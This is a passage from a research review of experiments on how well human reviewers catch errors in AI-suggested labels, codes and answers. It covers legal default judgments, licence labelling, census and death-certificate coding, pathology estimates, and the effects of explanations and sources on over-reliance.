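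The study measured over-reliance by looking for cases where a student with the tool accepted a wrong recommendation and a student without it judged the same requirement correctly. This is close to the strict definition of over-reliance, although it compares two different people. Over-reliance appeared across the requirements but affected few cases for each. Students lost less accuracy to it than they gained by following correct recommendations they would otherwise have missed.

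Worledge and colleagues also report that students caught most of the tool's 106 mistakes. If so, the students accepted at most 52, an undercorrection rate below 50%. At least 39 of the students' 91 mistakes must then have come from overruling the tool when it was right, an overcorrection rate of about 3% or more. These limits are loose but useful, because the matching software had already removed invented quotations. Reviewers could catch the remaining mistakes only by judging what the passages meant or finding what the tool had missed. Even with a checklist and ten minutes per case, the students may have let through almost half of them.

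### The court's decisions without the tool

Worledge and colleagues also audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment without help from AI. In 4% they found defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10% contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first. They estimate that the court may give more than a thousand wrong judgments a year in debt cases. An office that tests a suggestion tool should compare it with results like these, because the court had not been reviewing every file carefully.

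The court's mistakes also differ from the students'. Worledge and colleagues drew about half of the audited cases from requests for judgment, regardless of outcome. The court had rejected none of these on the grounds in the checklist, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The tool's largest benefit in the experiment was reducing false alarms, which might hardly appear at a court that rejects almost nothing. The tool could still improve the detection of defects more at the court than it did among the students. Students working alone caught 75% of the defects, which left limited room for improvement, while court staff have less time and evidently miss many. Worledge and colleagues also make this point about detection, and they plan a year-long study at the court.

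The audit may overstate how careless the court was. The research assistants spent more than three times as long on each case as the court's attorneys do. They also followed a list of requirements that the court was reviewing as of September 2025, although the cases dated from 2023 and 2024. Judges may also have knowingly let some technical errors pass, though that explanation is less convincing for a debt that was too old to sue over.

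### Weaknesses in the design

Defects were rare in the experiment, as they probably are in most collections of suggested labels. Two requirements had no defects, so the study can't show whether the tool helps reviewers notice a missing sworn declaration. The students were new to this work, whereas court staff often have months of experience and have handled hundreds of cases. A single session can't show whether experience would help staff spot wrong recommendations or lead them to decide that the tool is usually right and not worth checking.

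When a student ran out of time, the website marked the unfinished requirements as "Satisfied". About 94% of the requirements really were satisfied, so the unfinished ones usually counted as correct answers, and the rest counted as missed defects. If students without the tool ran out of time more often, this rule made the tool's effect on accuracy look smaller and its effect on missed defects look larger. The average review took well under ten minutes, so there may have been few unfinished items, but Worledge and colleagues don't give the number. They also don't explain why the analysis includes only 408 reviews, when 66 students with 12 cases each should have produced 792.

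Students with the tool received a recommendation, an explanation and quotations. The experiment had no group that saw recommendations without quotations, so it can't show how much the quotations contributed. Showing only a recommendation, such as "Satisfied", might have saved even more time but also led students to accept more mistakes.

The researchers didn't plant any errors either. The wrong recommendations were GPT-4.1's own mistakes, and the matching software kept reviewers from seeing invented quotations. The experiment therefore can't compare how well people catch invented passages with how well they catch real ones that don't meet the requirement. It shows only that reviewers can do well when software has already checked that the quotations exist.

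### Lawyers choosing among three labels

Tan, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *LicenseGPT*, tested practising lawyers on a task even closer to case labelling. The lawyers read dataset licences, which set out what people may do with a collection of data, and decided whether each one allows commercial use, forbids it or leaves the matter unclear. Four intellectual property lawyers with 8 to 20 years of experience first labelled 500 licences, discussing the labels until they agreed, and the researchers used these labels to train a language model.

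The same four lawyers then split into two groups to label ten new licences. The group without the model took an average of 108 seconds per licence, compared with 6 seconds for the group with it. Tan and colleagues report that the groups agreed on every licence and conclude that the model cut labelling time by 94% without reducing accuracy.

This conclusion goes too far because the researchers treated the unaided group's answers as correct, so that group automatically scored 100%. The other group's score shows that the lawyers agreed, which is less surprising when all four had settled the training labels together. The score also doesn't show that the lawyers caught any errors. If the model labelled all ten licences correctly, a lawyer who accepted every label without reading would have scored 100% too.

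In earlier tests, the model had matched the lawyers' labels only 64.3% of the time. At that rate, the chance of matching all ten is about 1%, so either these licences were easier than usual or the lawyers corrected several labels very quickly. Experienced lawyers may recognise a standard licence at a glance, but nobody can read an unfamiliar one in six seconds. An office that sees review time fall this much could plant some wrong labels to test whether its reviewers catch them.

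The same tests showed that well-written advice can be misleading. Tan and colleagues compared several models' labels, and the meaning of the accompanying text, with those of the lawyers. ChatGPT-4's text had a similarity score of 94.8%, the highest of any model, but its label matched the lawyers' only 18% of the time. The similarity score is a crude automatic measure, and newer models are much better. But a reviewer who judged these suggestions by whether they sounded like a lawyer's advice would have accepted many wrong labels.

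### Highlights and summaries

Software can also speed up review by directing people to the right part of a document. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students three complaints and asked them factual questions about each and whether the plaintiff should win. The students had a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, both or neither. The highlighting came from the model that wrote the summaries, and darker shading marked the words that had influenced it most.

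Students given only the highlighting finished in under 16 minutes on average, compared with more than 22 minutes for those without AI. The summary alone saved no time, and adding it to the highlighting seemed to reduce the time saved. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly.

Nielsen and colleagues found no sign that highlighting caused omission errors by drawing people away from the rest of the page. Students with highlighting were as likely as the others to scroll to the end of the complaint, and their wrong answers followed the same pattern. In a parallel study with the same participants, highlighting did not change the share of time they spent on each part of a document.

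However, the experiment gave students almost no errors to catch. Nielsen and colleagues started with 100 complaints and kept only those whose summaries two lawyers had both rated ready to publish. That excluded 42 summaries, including nine that neither lawyer had approved. The students also had no AI answers to accept or reject. They could usually tell when they had found the right passage, so they could work faster without guessing. A reviewer checking a label such as "private landlord", by contrast, can find a passage that seems to fit and still be wrong.

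In an earlier experiment that Nielsen and colleagues describe, Norkute and colleagues asked two legally trained employees of a legal publisher to review AI summaries of complaints for correctness and writing quality. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model cut the average review from 148 seconds to 83. Highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time, although it should have made it easy to see where the summary's wording came from.

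The two employees also said that the first kind of highlighting increased their trust in the summaries. Their faster review and greater trust could mean that checking had become easier, or that they were checking less. The employees had to submit work of acceptable quality, but the researchers had no finer measure of quality, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

### Invented material in finished work

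In these experiments, reviewers saw text extracted by software or the output of models trained for one task. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) instead studied general legal work with tools that generate free-form text. An earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that law students using GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. The 2026 trial used OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that plans its answer before writing, and Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources it retrieves.

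The 127 law students each had six tasks, such as writing a legal memo, drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), a University of Michigan law school publication, each did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The researchers varied the combinations at random.

They then looked for hallucinations in the finished assignments. They found 3 in work done with Vincent AI, 4 in work done without AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview, according to a passage quoted in vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025). If every student finished every task, each total comes from about 254 assignments. The difference of one between Vincent AI and no AI is far too small to support the advertising claim by vLex, which sells Vincent AI, that work done with the tool has fewer hallucinations than humans produce. The higher figure for o1-preview is more informative,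 because any material that the model invented had got past whatever checking the student did before submitting.

The totals don't measure how carefully the students checked. The finished work would contain 11 hallucinations whether o1-preview had produced 12 and the students caught one, or it had produced 100 and they caught 89. To calculate the undercorrection rate, the researchers would need to know what the tools had suggested as well as what the students submitted.

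Retrieval did not consistently make the work more accurate, though work done with Vincent AI contained few fabrications. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports significant gains in overall quality on four of the six tasks with each tool, mainly because the writing was clearer, better organised and more professional. The evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools, except that o1-preview improved accuracy when students analysed a single document they had been given.

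A later study that Schwarcz co-authored gives some evidence against another concern, that reviewers who rely on AI might stop learning the law they need to check relevance. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that students who used AI early in a project did better than the others in later stages, when nobody had it. They had apparently understood the material, but this doesn't show that they would have noticed a wrong suggestion.

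### Judges and risk scores

Most experiments with judges have concerned predictions. In many American courts, software estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another offence or miss a court date, and recommends conditions for release before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on these scores and found no evidence that judges rely on them too much. In the first randomised trial in a working court, covering 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their decisions were no more or less accurate about reoffending than those of judges who didn't see it.

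The 70% figure alone is weak evidence about automation bias, because a judge who follows a recommendation may have reached the same view independently. The similar error rates are better evidence that the score had no large effect. Nielsen and colleagues describe a second trial, in Polk County, Iowa, in which judges with the score did change their decisions, imposing both more lenient and harsher conditions, but reoffending did not change to match.

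Clerks reviewing labels may be less independent than these judges. Judges often have strong views about whom to release, and they can see things the score leaves out, such as a defendant's remorse. They also have reasons to depart from a prediction they think is accurate, such as deterring others. A clerk choosing a housing code has fewer reasons to resist a suggestion. A judge reviewing a risk score also doesn't have to check whether a suggested label exists. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded case classification from their review.

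Their review shows that overruling software doesn't prove that someone checked carefully. They describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which some judges made better decisions than they would have by following the algorithm's recommendations. Both these judges and those who did worse used information beyond the score, but only the better judges picked out the facts that mattered. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

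## Experiments outside law: which wrong suggestions people miss

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of planted error reviewers catch, using figures from company reports. None of the experiments with lawyers, law students or judges did this. The study recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks, and asked them to check emission values that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables. The task resembles reviewing a suggested label because a value could be missing from the table, or appear there without meeting the definition.

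### Emission values with planted errors

Each screen showed a table and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Participants had to mark the value as correct or incorrect. Scope 1 means a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions along its value chain. The rules for a correct value were at the bottom of the screen. For example, the value had to cover the whole company and be in tonnes, not a percentage.

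Beck and colleagues wrote the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes language models had made in earlier work on such tables. All participants reviewed the same ten tables. The suggestions for the first three were either all correct or all wrong, and the researchers scored only the other seven, four of which had wrong suggestions.

| Planted error | How to catch it | Participants who caught it |
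|---|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented value, such as one with two digits confused | Look for the number in the table | 82% |
| Real value from the wrong year or scope | Read the row and column headings | About 77% |
| Real value that breaks the definition | Apply the rules to the table | 31% |

Looking for the number is an existence check, like looking up code 60 in the eviction example. Reviewers need a relevance check to catch the other two errors. A value from the wrong year is like a repealed section or a statute from another state, and a value that breaks the definition is more like code 63.

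Participants caught values from the wrong cell almost as often as values that weren't in the table at all, but they did much worse when they had to apply a definition. If this comparison holds, the steep drop comes with applying a definition, not with moving from existence to relevance. Nearly one in five participants failed even the existence check, although the table was on the same screen.

The 31% figure almost certainly comes from a single table. Accuracy was very low for only two of the ten tables, BlackBerry's and JetBlue's, and Beck and colleagues left BlackBerry out of this comparison. With so many participants, the figure is accurate to within a few percentage points for JetBlue's table, but another table with the same kind of error could be much easier or harder.

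The errors differed in difficulty as well as kind. Ruling out a number in a short table is much quicker than ruling out an invented judgment. A fairer comparison would use many examples of each kind, including invented items that are hard to disprove and real items that obviously don't fit.

The AI suggested the correct value for BlackBerry's table, but only 21% of participants accepted it. To recognise it as correct, they had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions either from the average for the local electricity grid or from the electricity contracts they have signed. Automation bias could explain why 69% accepted the wrong value for JetBlue, but not why so few accepted the correct one for BlackBerry. Not knowing the rules well enough could explain both results.

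Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so nobody knows how many participants would have got JetBlue's value wrong on their own. The 69% is therefore an undercorrection rate, not a strict measure of over-reliance. If lack of knowledge was the main cause, telling people to be more suspicious of AI would have helped with JetBlue but done further harm with BlackBerry.

### Undercorrection and overcorrection

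Beck and colleagues measure the two kinds of mistake separately:

undercorrection rate = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

overcorrection rate = correct suggestions rejected ÷ all correct suggestions

Accuracy is the share of suggestions that participants correctly accepted or rejected. Rejecting a wrong suggestion counted as correct even if the participant then entered another wrong value.

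Suppose a clerk reviews 100 suggested codes, of which 10 are wrong. The clerk accepts 4 of the wrong codes and rejects 9 of the 90 correct ones. The undercorrection rate is 40%, the overcorrection rate is 10%, and accuracy is 87%. Accepting every suggestion would have given an accuracy of 90%. The clerk caught 6 errors but introduced 9, because there were many more correct codes than wrong ones.

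### Extra work, early errors, pay and attitudes to AI

Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The cost-benefit rule predicts that this extra work will discourage them from rejecting suggestions, and it did. They accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to click "incorrect". In a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent, the requirement made no difference to accuracy.

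Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so the change in accuracy equals three-sevenths of the fall in overcorrection minus four-sevenths of the rise in undercorrection. For accuracy to rise by two percentage points, overcorrection must have fallen by more than 4.7 points. BlackBerry's table may have contributed to that fall, since anything that made people reluctant to reject a value improved their results on that table.

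In their abstract, Beck and colleagues describe a more harmful effect, writing that the requirement "reduced human engagement" and made people accept more wrong suggestions. They don't mention the fall in overcorrection or the accuracy results. They also measured corrections, which are a poor guide to engagement because a participant can check a value carefully, find that the AI was right and leave it unchanged. The abstract of the 2026 published version, also called *Bias in the Loop*, no longer mentions engagement but still omits the fall in overcorrection.

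Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people could judge the suggestions while another corrects the rejected ones. Reviewers would then have no reason to accept a doubtful label just to avoid correcting it. But they might also reject more good labels, because they would no longer have to name a better code. The experiment gives little reason to expect that dividing the work would improve accuracy.

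Seeing three wrong or three correct suggestions at the start did not change how careful participants were later. They reviewed only ten tables, and anyone who overlooked the early errors had no reason to become suspicious. A clerk who sees the same software make correct suggestions for months might respond differently.

The offer of a bonus had no meaningful effect either. The most accurate 10% of those offered it received £0.75 on top of the basic £1.95, so the average gain was only 7.5 pence per person. A small bonus that few people win may change nothing, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a larger bonus reduced over-reliance. But even a large bonus can't help people apply a rule they don't understand.

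Attitudes to AI mattered more. At least a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong values and were less accurate, while sceptics rejected more values, including more correct ones. In their abstract, Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. But they could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways that made them better at the task. The regressions also linked performance to age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

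The high share of wrong suggestions favoured the sceptics. Suppose a sceptic catches 10 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions than an enthusiast but also rejects 5 points more of the correct ones. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is about 3.6 points more accurate. If only 7% were wrong, as with the Los Angeles court tool, the sceptic would be about 4 points less accurate. An office would therefore need to measure how often its own software is wrong before using this experiment to justify choosing sceptical reviewers.

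Review time was a poor sign of whether an individual answer was right. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. In the regressions, those who spent longer on the whole task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct values.

### Trained coders who see the first code

Statistical offices dealt with similar problems long before they had AI. A census form might give someone's job as "brain surgeon", and a clerk had to find the matching numeric code in a closed list of occupations. A computer can reject a code that isn't in the list. But according to a user guide for CSPro, a program for processing census data, the computer will not detect a code that is valid but wrong.

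Finding those errors takes a second coder. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, distinguishes two ways to do this. In dependent verification, the second coder sees the first coder's choice and decides whether to change it. In independent verification, one or more people code the same answer without seeing the first code, and a rule such as a majority vote determines the final code. A person reviewing a suggested label is doing dependent verification, with software as the first coder.

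Second coders who can see the first code tend to leave its errors in place. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that they miss half of the errors. In a test of this kind of verification on the 1965 census, three skilled coders independently coded a sample of forms, and the researchers treated the majority choice as correct. For a person's relationship to the head of the household, which had a simple one-digit code, verification reduced the errors in 1,147 cases from 19 to 9, or by 53%. For a person's industry, which had a three-digit code, it reduced the errors in 548 cases from 80 to 53, or by only 34%.

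Some of those 80 errors were debatable, since the three skilled coders all agreed on only 86% of the industry codes. Lyberg acknowledges that this probably makes dependent verification look less effective than it was. That explanation hardly applies to the one-digit code, where the skilled coders disagreed in only 5 of 1,152 cases and nearly half the errors still went uncorrected.

Independent verification finds more errors but takes longer and costs more. Lyberg describes a cheaper version in which two people code separately and a third joins only when they disagree. Two careless coders can still outvote a careful one. In one example, an instruction gives code 111 for a certain diagnosis, but a later instruction changes it to 123 if a second diagnosis is also present. Two coders who stop at the first instruction will outvote the one who reads on. Similarly, two clerks who see "private landlord"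 could outvote the one who found the subsidy.

Lyberg also argues that the best coders should do the original coding, not the checking, an idea that managers resisted. Suppose one group makes errors in 10% of cases and another in 20%, and both catch half of the errors they review. If the better group codes first, 5% of the final codes will be wrong, compared with 10% if it checks the weaker group's work. Swedish evaluations found that the share of errors that checkers caught was fairly stable. By the same arithmetic, halving the error rate of a suggestion tool would halve the errors its reviewers miss, provided they don't become less careful as the tool improves.

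The code list itself can cause errors. In a study of Sweden's labour force survey, only about 24% of the errors in industry codes were entirely the coder's fault, and most came from the code list or the instructions for using it. For the 1975 census, Statistics Sweden merged some occupations that coders had struggled to tell apart, such as tailors and dressmakers. The error rate for occupations fell from 13.5% in 1970 to almost 8%, although the 1975 census also had fewer items to code. A legal aid office whose reviewers keep confusing two codes could start by rewriting the definitions.

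### Suggested codes for causes of death

A study of American death certificates closely resembles a trial of suggested diagnosis codes, although people made the suggestions. Coders at the National Center for Health Statistics gave each medical condition on a certificate a numeric code from a closed list, a version of the International Classification of Diseases. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, asked ten of the unit's better coders to review colleagues' codes on 8,973 certificates. An expert coded the same certificates without seeing anyone else's work.

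By Harris and French's best estimate, the original codes contained 1,180 errors. The reviewers caught 811 and missed 369, an undercorrection rate of 31%. They also wrongly changed 357 correct codes, which implies an overcorrection rate of about 1.3%. Because the missed errors and the mistaken changes almost cancelled out, the reviewers reported an error rate of 4.24%, close to the estimated true rate of 4.27%. A manager who compared only these two rates would have concluded that the reviewers had found almost all the errors.

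Some of the 357 changes may have been harmless. Poor handwriting or vague instructions could leave a condition with more than one acceptable code, but the reviewers had to choose a single set for each certificate. Harris and French let their experts, the unit's best coders, enter alternatives. At least one of the two experts assigned to each certificate did so in 684 cases, but both did so in only 114, so they often disagreed about whether a case had more than one right answer.

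The reviewers also had unusually good conditions, since they knew that researchers would analyse their work and they had no production targets. In 1973, by contrast, the unit had paid cash awards for coding large volumes, and reviewers had to retype only the records they changed. Dependent verification that year gave an error rate of 2.5%, while independent verification in 1974, with almost the same staff and instructions, gave 3.2%. This suggests that reviewers miss more errors in ordinary work, and Harris and French cite earlier studies in which reviewers missed 30% to 70% of errors.

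The experts' results give a cleaner comparison, because the same six people worked under both conditions, on different batches. They found an error rate of 3.60% when they could see the codes of two earlier coders and 4.27% when they worked independently. Seeing other people's choices seems to have made even the best coders overlook errors.

Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report that coders checking existing codes missed at least half the errors. They also gave people a list of housing units and asked them to add any that were missing. Participants added only 81% of the missing units. A reviewer looking for missing legal labels may do worse, because a house is visible from the street, while the reason for a domestic abuse code may appear in one sentence of the notes.

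In all these coding studies, the first coder was a person, and people might trust software more or less than a colleague. Dolan (2026), writing for the news site PsyPost, reports an experiment in which experts were more likely to accept wrongly harsh decisions when they believed an AI had made them. If the same is true of codes, dependent verification may work even less well when the first code comes from software.

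### Pathologists who changed a correct answer

The studies of coding and emission values can't show whether a reviewer who accepted an error would have got the answer right alone. To find this out, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, gave the same task twice to 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen.

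A sample needs at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of that threshold. Among the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. In 29 cases this corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 estimates, similar to the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies.

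This is close to over-reliance in the strict sense, since the same person had previously given the right answer. But the 7% figure is hard to interpret because its denominator includes all the cases where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. If there were 100 cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, the experts would have given up their correct answer in 38% of them. Experts also vary from one occasion to the next, so they might have changed some of those 38 answers without AI. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task unaided.

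The AI brought estimates closer to the true percentage. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But harmful switches across the threshold outnumbered helpful ones by nine cases, a difference that could be chance. Choosing a legal label is more like deciding whether a sample passes the threshold than estimating a percentage, because a case with the wrong code may go to the wrong lawyer even if the reviewer nearly chose the right code.

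Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In their statistical model of the final estimate, the expert's original estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would therefore end up near 30%, on the other side of the threshold. Giving good independent advice about half the weight can be reasonable, so these figures alone don't prove bias. A reviewer choosing between codes 61 and 63 also can't settle halfway, though seeing 63 on the screen might make them less sure of 61.

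For half the images in each round, the experts had only ten seconds. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one equally often with and without the time limit, 19 times in 280 estimates each. But with the limit, these wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it, and the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight overall. The numbers are too small to rule out that time pressure makes such switches more common. A ten-second countdown may also feel different from a long queue of cases.

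More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Experts also felt more confident with its help, and those who reported more confidence when they had that help followed the AI more closely. Perhaps confidence made them less careful, or perhaps agreeing with the AI made them confident. Either way, an office that rechecks only the labels its reviewers feel unsure about could miss the ones where the AI has misled them.

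### Applying the findings to legal labels

Suppose software suggests 1,000 legal codes and 70 are wrong. If reviewers performed like the death certificate coders, they would accept about 22 of the wrong codes and change about 13 correct codes to wrong ones, leaving about 35 errors. If every wrong code were as hard to catch as JetBlue's emission value, and the reviewers knew as little about the rules as the people who reviewed that value, they would accept 48 of the 70.

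The coding studies are the better guide for a legal aid office with a closed list. Their participants were trained staff who did this work professionally, and the same weakness appeared in two countries and several kinds of code. The emission experiment used members of the public with a short tutorial, who may have more in common with new intake volunteers than with housing lawyers. A lawyer who knows the rules on subsidised housing should catch far more than 31% of the errors that depend on them, but would have to open the lease to do so.

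Suggestions are also harder to check in legal files. Each death certificate had about three codes, and all the evidence was on one form. In the Los Angeles court cases, the evidence was spread over about 55 pages. Even trained reviewers who know the law well might therefore miss more than a third of the wrong labels, unless the software takes them to the right page.

Finally, statistical offices count a code as correct if it matches what is on the form, even when the form is wrong. In Lyberg's example, a dentist writes "brain surgeon" on a questionnaire, and the coder who enters the number for brain surgeons has made no coding error. But a legal aid client needs a label that fits their actual problem. If the intake notes wrongly describe a subsidised flat as an ordinary private tenancy, a reviewer who compares the suggested code only with the notes will accept code 63. An evaluation that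 uses the same notes to decide the right answer will count that as correct.

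## Experiments on what the review screen shows

Designers of a review screen choose whether a suggested label is pre-filled or appears in a list, what evidence is shown beside it, and how much work it takes to accept or reject it. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly with medical notes, quiz questions and puzzles. In the main experiments, the wrong suggestions were real items that didn't fit, such as a real medical term for the wrong condition. The results therefore show how well people check relevance, but give little evidence about how well they catch invented items.

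### Lists of candidates and pre-filled labels

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), Levy, Agrawal and colleagues asked 18 clinicians, 14 of them third- or fourth-year medical students, to label patients' notes. They had to match each phrase that named a symptom, drug or procedure to one of more than 400,000 concepts in a medical vocabulary. "MS", for example, could mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a heart valve disease. The task is similar to picking a statute from a whole legal code.

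In the first stage, the clinicians marked a phrase and then looked for its label. Five had only a search box. Six also saw a list of ten candidate labels, which included a correct one 83% of the time. Another seven saw the same lists, but the researchers had secretly removed the correct label from some of them. The table shows how often the clinicians searched beyond the ten candidates.

| Phrases | Group with full lists | Group with some labels removed |
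|---|---|---|
| Right label on both groups' lists | 17% | 17% |
| Right label on neither group's list | 85% | 82% |
| Right label only on the full lists | 15% | 73% |

Both groups usually searched when the software had no good suggestion. But they had also learned which phrases it handled well, and they searched less when the right label was unexpectedly missing for one of those. For these phrases, the group with removed labels recorded a right label 53% of the time, compared with 76% in the other two groups. Some chose "ultrasonography" when the note referred to an echocardiogram, and others marked the phrase as having no matching concept. The reduced searching is enough to explain the drop, since if people who searched succeeded 76% of the time and everyone else failed, the result would be about 55%.

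The lists halved the median time per label, from six seconds to three. On hard phrases, even clinicians whose list lacked the right label took no longer than those with no list.

In the second stage, the software also marked phrases and filled in their labels before the clinicians began. Its suggestions covered about three-quarters of the concepts in the notes, and 85% of its labels were right. Clinicians accepted over 99% of the entries that were fully correct. The median clinician left 17% of the wrong labels unchanged, with a range of 8% to 58%. The clinician who left the most wrong labels unchanged had been more accurate than average in the first stage, and the one who left the fewest had found fewer right labels than average. An office therefore can't assume its most skilled people are its best reviewers.

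Pre-filled labels had a clearer effect on omissions. Clinicians who saw pre-filled labels found 58% of the concepts the software had left unmarked, while those who didn't found 74%. Compared with their own results on comparable phrases in the first stage, clinicians with pre-filled labels did 12 percentage points worse on average, while the others did 4 points better. None of the clinicians with pre-filled labels seemed to notice the decline, and all of them said in the exit survey that the labels had made it easier to find the remaining concepts.

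The groups were small, with only three people working without pre-filled labels, and the published group sizes add up to 17, not 18. The finding on omissions is more convincing than it would otherwise be with such small groups, because it compares people with their own earlier work. The study can't show whether lists lead to fewer commission errors than pre-filled labels, because everyone in the second stage had the lists and only those three people had them without pre-filled labels. For the tenant in the eviction example, the most likely harm from a pre-filled code 61 is that nobody adds code 37 for domestic abuse.

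Pre-filling may not save much time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared 410 online workers who labelled texts with or without a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made workers more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. The model appeared much more accurate when scored against labels people had chosen with its help than against independent labels. An office that measures its software's accuracy by how often reviewers agree with its suggestions will overestimate that accuracy in the same way.

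### Written reasons and source passages

Many products show a short argument for each suggestion. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested such arguments in experiments with 1,626 people, who judged beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. On the LSAT questions, the AI was right 65% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Others also saw a one- or two-sentence argument for that answer, written by one of the researchers. When the AI's answer was wrong, the argument for it was plausible but also wrong.

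People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score did better than either people or the AI alone. On the LSAT questions, they scored about 20% higher than unaided participants. Adding an argument brought no significant further gain on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without it and 88% with it. For the beer reviews and LSAT questions, arguments helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. But on book reviews, arguments improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong.

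Bansal and colleagues also tried showing an argument for the AI's second-choice answer when its confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Yet 63% of LSAT participants who saw this version found the AI useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the answer and confidence score. Reviewers' opinions of an explanation therefore don't reliably show whether it helps them.

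*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that sources had a different effect from arguments. In the experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no style factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI's answer came with an explanation, three links to web pages, both or neither.

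| What the screen showed | Participants right when the AI was right | Participants right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 32% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

With sources alone, the undercorrection rate was 68%, ten percentage points lower than with a bare answer. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that improvement. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy might still prefer the screen with both. If 7% of the answers were wrong, as with the Los Angeles court tool, participants would get about 76% right with both and 70% with sources alone. These participants had good reason to follow the AI, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Trained reviewers should reject fewer correct suggestions, so omitting the explanation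 should reduce their accuracy less.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24% if sources were available but they opened none. More careful people may have opened more sources, which could explain the difference. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on questions when they opened a source. The sources were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate, but participants who opened one when the AI was wrong still answered incorrectly almost two-thirds of the time. The links led to whole pages, such as a country's entry in an online factbook, so readers had to find the fact themselves. A link to the exact passage might work better, but Kim and colleagues didn't test one.

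Explanations can reduce commission errors when they make the mistake easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes with four possible exits and an AI that chose the right one 80% of the time. Drawing the AI's route on the maze lowered the undercorrection rate in large mazes. The estimated difference was 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76), in the units of the statistical model, not percentage points. It was 0.92 in medium mazes, with an interval that included zero, and only 0.16 in small mazes, which people could solve themselves about as easily as they could follow the line.

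The format of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people did no better than with no explanation. When the line turned blue where it passed through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version.

Every wrong route in these mazes crossed a wall, so each mistake was visible. A wrong legal label may have no such visible sign, since the lease clause cited for code 63 is real. A legal equivalent of the blue line would show the subsidy passage next to the definition it contradicts. Highlighting relevant words may save time without helping reviewers spot mistakes, as it did for law students in Nielsen and colleagues' study.

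### Citations, trust and a mark that says "exists"

A source can also make people trust a suggestion even if they don't open the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions.

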